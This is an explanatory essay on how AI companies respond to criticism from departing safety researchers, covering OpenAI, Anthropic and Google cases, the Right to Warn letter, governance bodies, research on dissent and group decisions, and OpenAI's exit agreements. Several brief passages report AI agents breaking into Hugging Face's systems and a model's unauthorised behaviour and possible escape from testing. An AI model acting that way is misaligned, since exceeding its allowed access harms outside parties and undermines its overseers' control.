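# How AI institutions handle dissent and public criticism from departing safety researchers

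## Who leaves, what they say and who has to respond

Companies that build advanced AI models employ researchers to work out how those models could do harm and how to prevent it. Since 2020, some of these researchers have left, not always by choice, and then said publicly that their former employer was taking risks it should not. Most of the well-known cases come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rivals Anthropic and Google. All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models.

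Dissent is open disagreement by a current or former member of an institution with its decisions or its account of the facts. Some older fields, such as nuclear regulation, have formal procedures for it. AI companies have mostly decided how to respond case by case, often while the press was covering the dispute.

### The job and the pay

The term "safety researcher" covers several different jobs. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, had led safety work for both product launches and speculative long-term systems, according to Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Launch work means testing a model before customers get it, for instance to see whether it would help someone build a weapon and whether its safeguards hold when users try to get around them. Long-term work is mostly about alignment, the effort to keep AI systems working toward human goals, including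 future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers also investigate accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. Two of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed that autumn had helped investigate the break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

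Safety researchers see information that outsiders get late or never. Before a release, they can try out half-trained versions of a model, read the logs of what it did in tests, and hear colleagues argue about whether a bad result matters. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had raised, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was weighing that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers could not have noticed the problem because they did not have the model. But researchers' knowledge is also limited, since someone on one team may not know what another team has already fixed.

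Much of these researchers' pay is equity, meaning shares or similar units in the company. They earn it in instalments, and the part they have already earned is their vested equity. Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so staff who want to sell often depend on tender offers, which are sales arranged by the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this gives the employer a lot of leverage. A researcher can leave and still depend for years on the goodwill of the firm she wants to criticise. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing the non-disparagement clause in the company's exit agreement, which forbids criticism whether or not it is true.

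OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Associated Press reported, which should loosen this hold on its staff once any limits on selling expire.

### Four kinds of dissent

There are at least four kinds of unhappy departure, though news coverage tends to treat them all as whistleblowing. A company that mistakes one kind for another will probably respond badly.

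The most visible departures are resignations with a public warning. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team (its group for controlling AI much smarter than people), resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A company can check the complaint about computing power against its records, while the one about priorities is a judgment. A sensible response begins by identifying the factual claims, checking them and publishing the results. Sometimes there are none, as when Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" without specifying why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers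 Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The only useful response to a letter like that is to ask its author what he meant.

A person who reports wrongdoing to an authority may still work at the company, and her report may never become public. She tells a regulator, or another recipient recognised by law, that the company has broken a rule or created a danger. The report is a protected disclosure if, because of its content and recipient, the law forbids the employer to punish her for making it. The company then has little discretion. It should keep its records, cooperate with the authority, and make sure that no manager retaliates by dismissing her, demoting her or cutting her pay.

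A leaker passes confidential information to someone who has no right to it, such as a journalist or a competitor, and usually hopes to stay unnamed. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking after an internal investigation, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Companies have good reason to care about leaks, because a document that explains how to defeat a safeguard is useful to attackers whatever the leaker's motive. But establishing that someone leaked information doesn't show whether it reveals a safety problem, so an alleged leak calls for one inquiry into who disclosed what to whom and another into the safety problem it may reveal.

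Other disputes are about strategy or values, and both sides may agree on nearly all the facts. Shaya Zarkesh quit Anthropic in the summer of 2026 after leading a research infrastructure team, which is not a safety post. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) granted that the company's founders were sincere but saw their sincerity as the source of the problem. Zarkesh argued that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to excuse compromises on safety. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in February 2026, over the company's advertising plans, was also largely a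 dispute of this kind. An investigator can't settle such disputes, so the people responsible for the decision should explain their reasons. If the dispute is about the company's purpose, the board should explain its reasons too.

Real cases fit more than one of these categories, and the parties often disagree about which one applies. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers said the company was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders.

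### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit is clean, but a manager who loses a customer learns only that something is wrong, not what. Complaining explains the problem, but it takes effort and is sometimes punished. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work. The possibility of exit also makes voice more effective, because managers listen more closely to people who might leave.

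Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation loses its best critics. According to Nolan, Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risk had left. If he was right, those who remained had fewer allies in internal arguments. Dissent can also become ineffective when people stay. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts, where their doubts became routine and harmless.

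A public resignation combines exit and voice, because the researcher gives up her job and explains why. Hirschman thought this made most sense when people can't escape the consequences by leaving. A citizen who gives up on the state schools, for example, must still live among the people those schools educate. Researchers who fear a catastrophe are in the same position. When Adler announced his departure, he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family, a danger he would face wherever he worked.

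In the framework's terms, a non-disparagement clause allows exit but penalizes the voice that would otherwise come with it.

### The cases in order

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier developers between 2023 and September 2026. A list that also takes in dismissals, and starts with Google, is longer:

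- **December 2020, Google:** Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the ethical AI team, departs after a dispute over a paper on large language models; Google calls it a resignation and Gebru a firing.
- **May 2023, Google:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves in order to speak freely about risk.
- **February 2024, OpenAI:** William Saunders resigns from the Superalignment team.
- **April 2024, OpenAI:** Kokotajlo leaves, having lost confidence that the company will behave responsibly.
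- **April 2024, OpenAI:** The company dismisses Aschenbrenner and Izmailov.
- **May 2024, OpenAI:** Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, resign.
- **June 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind:** Thirteen current and former employees publish the "Right to Warn" letter.
- **January 2025, OpenAI:** Adler announces his departure.
- **January 2026, OpenAI:** The company dismisses a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and denies any connection.
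- **February 2026, Anthropic:** Sharma resigns.
- **February 2026, OpenAI:** Hitzig resigns in a newspaper essay.
- **July 2026, several companies:** More than 1,100 employees ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.
- **September 2026, Anthropic:** Jacob Coxon resigns over the risk of human extinction, in a post that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, date to the 9th.
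- **Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI:** David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, quits and urges AI companies to run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.
- **Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI:** The company dismisses Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

Departures have continued since. Vie McCoy had resigned from OpenAI by 5 December, warning that humans might one day have to yield to machines, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

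OpenAI accounts for more than half of these entries. Its researchers may have more to object to, its staff may be more willing to talk, or reporters may watch it more closely. A list of public cases isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it leaves out everyone who left quietly, including anyone who kept quiet because of a contract.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of 4 June 2024, is still the fullest statement of what the critics want. Seven of its thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind. The other six were anonymous, four of them OpenAI employees at the time and two former OpenAI employees. In total, eleven signatories were from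 OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, as TIME reported. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the signatories said, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stop those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. In the signatories' view, ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the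 risks are not yet illegal.

That last step was the letter's main legal point, and it has held up fairly well. Sayidali and colleagues tested it on the Hugging Face break-in by asking whether existing US law would have protected an employee who saw beforehand that the model might escape its test environment and told a government body. They concluded that this is unclear, since she could not point to a violation. California has since passed a statute on frontier AI, SB 53, but by their reading it protects safety disclosures only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

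The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not retaliate against such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
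3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

A company could adopt the first three without giving up any secret it has a right to keep, but the fourth is harder. The signatories softened it by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go to the public. How the fourth works in practice therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed", which the letter does not specify. An employee who has merely lost an argument may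 sincerely conclude that the process failed, while a company can always find its own process adequate.

### Who has to respond

The three dismissed OpenAI researchers addressed their own letter, published in October 2026, to the company's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* shows that OpenAI's research leaders wrote the reply, rather than any of the addressees. Critics often address several parties at once, and those parties have very different powers. OpenAI is the example here because its arrangements are the best documented.

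Management can do the most and act the fastest. It can delay a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, or stop training, as OpenAI did with its most advanced models the week before that delay. It also sets exit terms, disciplines staff and writes the public reply, which is awkward when management is being criticized. The Safety Advisory Group also sits at this level. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the group as an internal body that assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. Leadership can decline to follow them.

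A board can overrule or replace management, at least on paper. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days, after about 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission, under a nonprofit parent. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) obliges the corporation's directors to consider only that mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. Those directors may therefore no longer answer a dissenter by saying that a delay would cost too much.

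The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. In late 2025 it had four members and was led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to Fortune (2025). Delaware's conditions bar its chair from the corporation's board, as summarised in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The committee's known power is over releases, so it is not well suited to handling a complaint that managers punished someone for speaking.

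Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that a developer lets test its models or inspect its safety practices. They can investigate and report but cannot stop anything. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reviewed the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot report what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but objected mainly that they fall short of Altman's pledge that September to embed evaluators with the same access as employees.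 The projects are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is the sort of question Leike had raised about the promised computing power.

Finally, regulators have the widest powers, but only over a narrow set of questions. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. But regulators can only enforce rules that exist, and there are still none for many of the dangers that researchers have resigned over. An official who thinks the critic is right may therefore be unable to order a company to act.

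## What a departing researcher's criticism is worth as evidence

Everyone who might respond to a departing researcher, from managers to regulators, has to decide how much of the criticism to believe. True criticism alerts them to a danger, but even false criticism may help them, because answering it makes them re-examine their own reasons. Philosophers defended false criticism on these grounds in the nineteenth century, and psychologists have since tested the idea on groups of students.

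### Why a mistaken critic can be useful

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defense of dissent, John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be mistaken. The opinion might be true, or might contain some truth that the accepted view leaves out. Mill also defended the expression of false opinions, because people who never have to answer an objection can hold a true belief as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it, and in time the belief stops affecting what they do. For instance, everyone at an AI company may correctly believe that a model is safe to release, but if nobody has disputed this for a year, few of them will remember which tests the belief depends on or what result would have changed their minds.

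Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them", since second-hand summaries are usually feeble. Where no real opponents existed, he thought people should imagine the best arguments a devil's advocate could produce. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

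The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that scientists always rely on background assumptions to decide which hypothesis their data support, and that they find it hard to notice an assumption all their colleagues share. For example, when a model gives testers no useful help with building a weapon, that is evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Someone who doubts that they did will raise the question, even if the team takes its own thoroughness for granted and doesn't think to ask.

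Longino treated objectivity as something a community achieves by exposing its assumptions to criticism. She listed four requirements: recognised places to publish criticism, shared standards for judging it, a community that changes its beliefs in response, and intellectual authority that doesn't depend on rank. AI companies do badly on most of these. Management controls what staff may publish, and the person judging a criticism is often the critic's boss. Departing researchers also fall short of Longino's requirements if they ignore every reply or appeal to standards nobody else accepts.

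### When dissent gets in the way

Some dissent does more harm than good. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, described two ways in which such dissent has slowed climate science. First, it wasted researchers' time. Critics kept raising objections that researchers had already answered, and because politicians and newspapers repeated them, the researchers had to answer again. In 2005 a US congressman, Joe Barton, demanded that Michael Mann, one of the scientists behind a famous graph of rising temperatures, hand over details of his funding, his computer code and his research history. Barton had no authority to compel this, but Mann still had to get legal advice and lost a good deal of working time. Second, scientists who watch a colleague go through this may become afraid and state their own findings more weakly than the evidence allows. Biddle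 and Leuschner had some testimony that this had happened but accepted that the question needed more research.

They proposed four conditions that are jointly enough to make dissent from a hypothesis harmful to inquiry:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards in the field.
3. It guards against risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
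4. Those risks fall largely on different people.

Their clearest example of the middle two is bisphenol A, a chemical suspected of causing harm because it resembles the hormone estrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to ill effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen.

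A typical safety resignation doesn't meet the third condition, because the researcher wants the company to accept losses, say from delaying a product, to reduce the risk to the public. The conditions fit a company that uses badly designed tests to dispute evidence of danger much better than they fit the researchers who leave it. A departing researcher's criticism can still be harmful, since Biddle and Leuschner never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions. For example, a small safety team that has to rebut the same mistaken accusation every month has less time to test models, regardless of whose interests the accusation serves.

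Other philosophers doubt that anyone can draw this line reliably. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) examined two popular tests of whether a dissenter deserves a hearing: that she responds to criticism of her own views, and that she shares some standards with the people she criticises. They concluded that both fail. Both could misfire at an AI company. A researcher under a confidentiality agreement can't answer a detailed rebuttal, so she would look unresponsive. And the quarrel is often about the standards themselves, for example whether the company must show that a model is safe or the critic must show that it is dangerous. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's later book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, adds that the usual strategies against bad dissent are ineffective and can make matters worse.

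*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a critique of Biddle and Leuschner's account, argues that dissent becomes harmful through skewed research combined with effective publicity. Outside agendas and severe consequences may contribute to harmful dissent, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. This is probably the most useful of these proposals to a company, because the company can check whether a claim distorts the evidence, and whether it is spreading, without having to classify the person who made it.

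### What experiments on groups found

Mill's argument is partly a prediction about how people behave, and psychologists have tested something close to it. They started with a case where group discussion failed. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had 228 students choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to four each for B and C. In 18 four-person groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of the groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together the members still had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

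Discussion did little to correct this. When the information each member held favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. All seven groups that chose A included at least two people who had preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had predicted this result because a fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows, and because people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

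Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best option stays hidden until members combine what each of them alone knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) meta-analyzed 65 such studies. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Money doesn't seem to solve the problem, since groups with financial incentives and a common goal still usually chose the inferior option in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*. Full disclosure doesn't completely solve it either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had individuals form a view from partial information and then read a discussion containing all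 of it. These individuals still hardly ever found the best option.

Disagreement can help a group choose correctly even when every member starts out wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to pick an airline pilot from four candidates, and formed the groups according to which candidate each member already favoured. When all three favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose correctly. When the members favoured different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26%) did. When the members disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous ones, and brought up more of the available information. The rise from 7% to 26% is the closest result here to a direct test of Mill's claim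 about false opinions, but it was barely statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Many managers would prefer to get this benefit without a real dispute, by appointing a devil's advocate. Nemeth tested this by having students decide on compensation in a personal injury case. Each student read comments on a screen that she thought came from others in her group, but the experimenters had written them all. Everyone started out favouring a low award. One supposed member argued for a high one. Some students were led to think she believed in it, and others that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, but her arguments were identical in both cases. Students who faced the believer went on to consider both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly produced more reasons for what they already thought.

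*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Only the real dissenter led people to generate more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, even though one kind of devil's advocate was known to believe the position she had been told to argue and so should have been almost the same as a real dissenter. Nemeth's explanation is that an appointed critic shows no courage, and that listeners know they can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part.

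An appointed devil's advocate is still probably better than no critic, but less useful than a colleague who really disagrees. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups left to discuss freely, but had more personal conflict. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that genuine differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that confirmed their view.

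The direction of these results is more likely to hold in AI companies than the percentages are. The subjects were mostly students who spent an hour or two on an invented problem with a right answer. Company staff can look things up and take weeks over a decision, which should help. But their knowledge is divided between teams, and they probably find it harder to speak up because they have bosses, shares and friendships to think about.

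A more serious limit is that these experiments tested dissenters who took part in the discussion before the group decided, which a researcher who has resigned can no longer do. The experiments are good evidence for listening to her while she still works at the company, but weaker evidence that her public letter will improve its decisions. If only she knew some relevant fact, her colleagues may now have to decide without it.

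### One critic, in numbers

Whether her claim is true is a separate matter from whether it makes people think. The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented figures, a board thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has broken a safety commitment. If it has, there is a 30% chance that a researcher who leaves will say so publicly. If it hasn't, there is a 5% chance that she will make the accusation anyway, perhaps because she misunderstood what she saw. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6. The board's starting odds are 1 to 4, so after she makes the accusation they are 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

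Expressed as counts, 200 of 1,000 companies in this position have broken the commitment, and 60 of those 200 get a public critic. The other 800 have kept it, and 40 of them get a critic too. So 60 of the 100 critics are right.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 5% should end up at 24%, and someone who began at 50% should end up at 86%, even if they agree about how reliable the critic is. Some public arguments over whether to "believe" a researcher are therefore about how much people trusted the company beforehand. The ratio matters just as much. If leavers made false accusations 15% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio would fall to 2 and the board would end up at only 33%. A critic's motives affect the calculation only by changing one of the two probabilities of speaking.

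The likelihood ratio also depends on which claim is being assessed. OpenAI's records could have disproved Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, so a careful person would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Mrinank Sharma's warning was general enough that he could have written it on leaving almost any frontier developer. His letter therefore has a ratio close to 1 for the claim that Anthropic had broken a specific commitment, and it should barely change anyone's mind about that. It may still be good evidence that someone well placed to judge is frightened.

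### What silence is worth

Most people who leave AI companies criticise nobody, which is sometimes reassuring. In the example, a departing employee says nothing with probability 70% if the company broke its commitment and 95% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.74, so her silence lowers the board's estimate of the probability that the company broke its commitment from 20% to about 16%.

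Now suppose that leavers have signed an agreement that makes them a tenth as likely to speak, so the probability is 3% if the company broke its commitment and 0.5% if it didn't. Silence is now almost certain in either case (97% and 99.5%), so it lowers the estimate only to about 19.6%. It gives almost none of the reassurance it would have given without the agreement.

The difference grows with the number of researchers who leave. The table assumes that each of them knew the facts and decided independently whether to speak.

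| What the board observes | Chance the commitment was broken, if leavers can speak freely | The same, if an agreement deters them |
|---|---|---|
| One leaver, who speaks | 60% | 60% |
| One leaver, who stays silent | 16% | 19.6% |
| Ten leavers, all silent | 1% | 16% |
| Ten leavers, one of whom speaks | 9% | 54% |

The silence of ten departing researchers bound by the agreement reassures the board about as much as the silence of one who was free to talk. This should worry a company, because if its staff can speak freely and only one in ten complains, the silence of the other nine is a strong reply to the critic. The company loses that reply if it binds all ten to silence.

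Real departing researchers don't decide independently whether to speak, and many know nothing relevant, so the figures for ten people exaggerate how much a board could learn. How strongly an agreement deters people depends on its terms. A non-disparagement clause forbids true criticism as well as unfounded criticism. If it deterred mainly the unfounded kind, as a company may hope, the few critics who did speak would deserve more belief. Outsiders who don't know the agreement exists will mistake enforced silence for voluntary silence and feel safer than they should.

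### More critics, or the same one again

Suppose a second researcher makes the same accusation. If she saw the evidence herself and would have spoken regardless of what the first one did, her statement has its own ratio of 6, and the board's estimate rises from 60% to 90%. If she is only repeating what the first critic told her, the estimate stays at 60%. A second statement should therefore count as corroboration only if it does not merely repeat the first.

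Most real cases lie in between. Two people who worked on the same investigation, as two of the dismissed OpenAI researchers did on the Hugging Face break-in, can confirm each other's memory of the evidence, but they may share a misreading of it. If the second critic's statement were worth a ratio of 2, for example, the board would end up at 75%. People tend to give repetition too much weight, which *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes as a failure to control for repetition biases. The only remedy is to ask each critic what she saw herself and what she heard from others.

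Repetition can also sway a whole group through an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a question base their beliefs on what others appear to believe. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a standard model of this in 1992. In a simplified version, an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three. People announce their verdicts in turn, hearing the earlier verdicts but not each other's clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own clue.

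If the first two people both announce "unsafe", the third can infer that both their clues pointed that way. Even if her own clue points to "safe", it is outnumbered two to one, so she announces "unsafe" as well. Everyone after her is in the same position, because nobody after the second person reveals anything new. A thousand people who agree, each behaving rationally, then provide no more evidence than two clues. With these figures, the crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five.

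Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added two more mechanisms. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so a danger that is constantly in the news seems more probable. People also sometimes endorse a view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think, which can produce a reputational cascade. When the two combine, a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. It can stay within a small group, such as a circle of activists, and the same could happen inside a company. Staff may sign warnings they only half believe if alarm is fashionable, or keep their doubts to themselves if they are expected to show confidence.

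A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein thought that campaigns to start cascades often do good by forcing attention onto long-ignored problems, but can also produce mass anxiety about trivial risks. Both companies and critics can run such campaigns.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that a criticism's reach has little to do with its value as evidence. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, Lichtenberg reported, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Leike in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Leike had co-led a safety team, so rank can hardly explain the difference. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, which gave Coxon a much more receptive audience. Coxon's warning may still be true, but its popularity should not make anyone more confident in it.

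The reaction of some of Coxon's colleagues is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both had inside knowledge and were criticising a company that still employed them. But they spoke after Coxon and presumably shared many of the same conversations, so they aren't fully independent witnesses. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is much easier to check than his estimate of extinction risk.

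### Who leaves and who stays

Hubinger and Benton are useful partly because they stayed. Researchers who resign over safety tend to be the most worried, and to be able to afford to leave because they have savings, another job or no family depending on their shares. Only some of them criticise the company afterwards, and the public learns the names only of those whom reporters found interesting. A large company will nearly always have at least one critic among its leavers. With the 5% figure from the earlier example, 50 leavers would include at least one accuser 92% of the time even if the company had kept every commitment. A newspaper reader who sees one critic and doesn't know how many people left can't tell this company from one that behaved much worse.

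The people who stay aren't a fair sample either. Some stay because they have looked at the evidence and find the risks acceptable. Others stay because they have shares they can't yet sell, think they can do more good inside, or don't want to admit that they spent years on a mistake. The sample is also skewed before anyone is hired, because people who think a company is reckless seldom apply to it.

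Departures can make a workforce look less worried about risk even when nobody has changed their mind. In a hypothetical team of 100 researchers, 40 think the company is taking unacceptable risks. Over a year, half of the worried researchers leave, as do a tenth of the others. A survey of the 74 who remain would find 27% worried, while a survey of the 26 who left would find 77%. The company could honestly quote the first figure and its critics the second, although 40% of the original team was worried.

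A board can correct for this selection better than the public can. It can find out how many people left, what agreements they signed and which of them worked on the matter in dispute, and it can ask the same question of those who stayed and those who left. Selection matters less for a narrow factual question, such as how much computing power a team received, than for a broad one, such as whether the company is reckless, where the answers depend heavily on who is left to ask.

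## Setting exit terms: non-disparagement clauses and equity

A board checking a critic's claim will often need to ask other former employees, and what they can say depends on the exit agreements they signed. Companies usually write these agreements long before they know who will object, or to what. OpenAI's were unusually harsh, and they are the best documented because former employees leaked them.

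### What OpenAI asked people to sign

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, outsiders wondered why almost nobody who had left OpenAI would talk about the company. Leike's first public message was only "I resigned." On 17 May, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She had seen the company's exit agreement, which forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

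A former employee who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, according to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after Piper's story. Signers also promised not to interfere with the company's relationships with its staff, investors and suppliers. The post treated this as a ban on almost anything that might hurt the business, but Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought it was only meant to stop people from luring those staff, investors and suppliers away.

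Former employees then leaked hundreds of pages of exit documents. A standard letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their units, OpenAI's term for its shares. In at least two cases, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect her equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

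Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, believing that he was giving up nearly $2 million in equity. He remained free to explain why he had left and to confirm publicly how much equity was at stake, which people who had signed could not do.

The day after Piper's story, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any of its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening". The leaked papers made it harder to believe that he had not known. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity, which included the power to cancel that equity. Other executives had signed the letter and the non-disparagement agreement. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019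 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause or knew how the company was using it. But if he approved the power it gave the company without understanding it, a board should want to fix that almost as urgently as if he had approved it knowingly.

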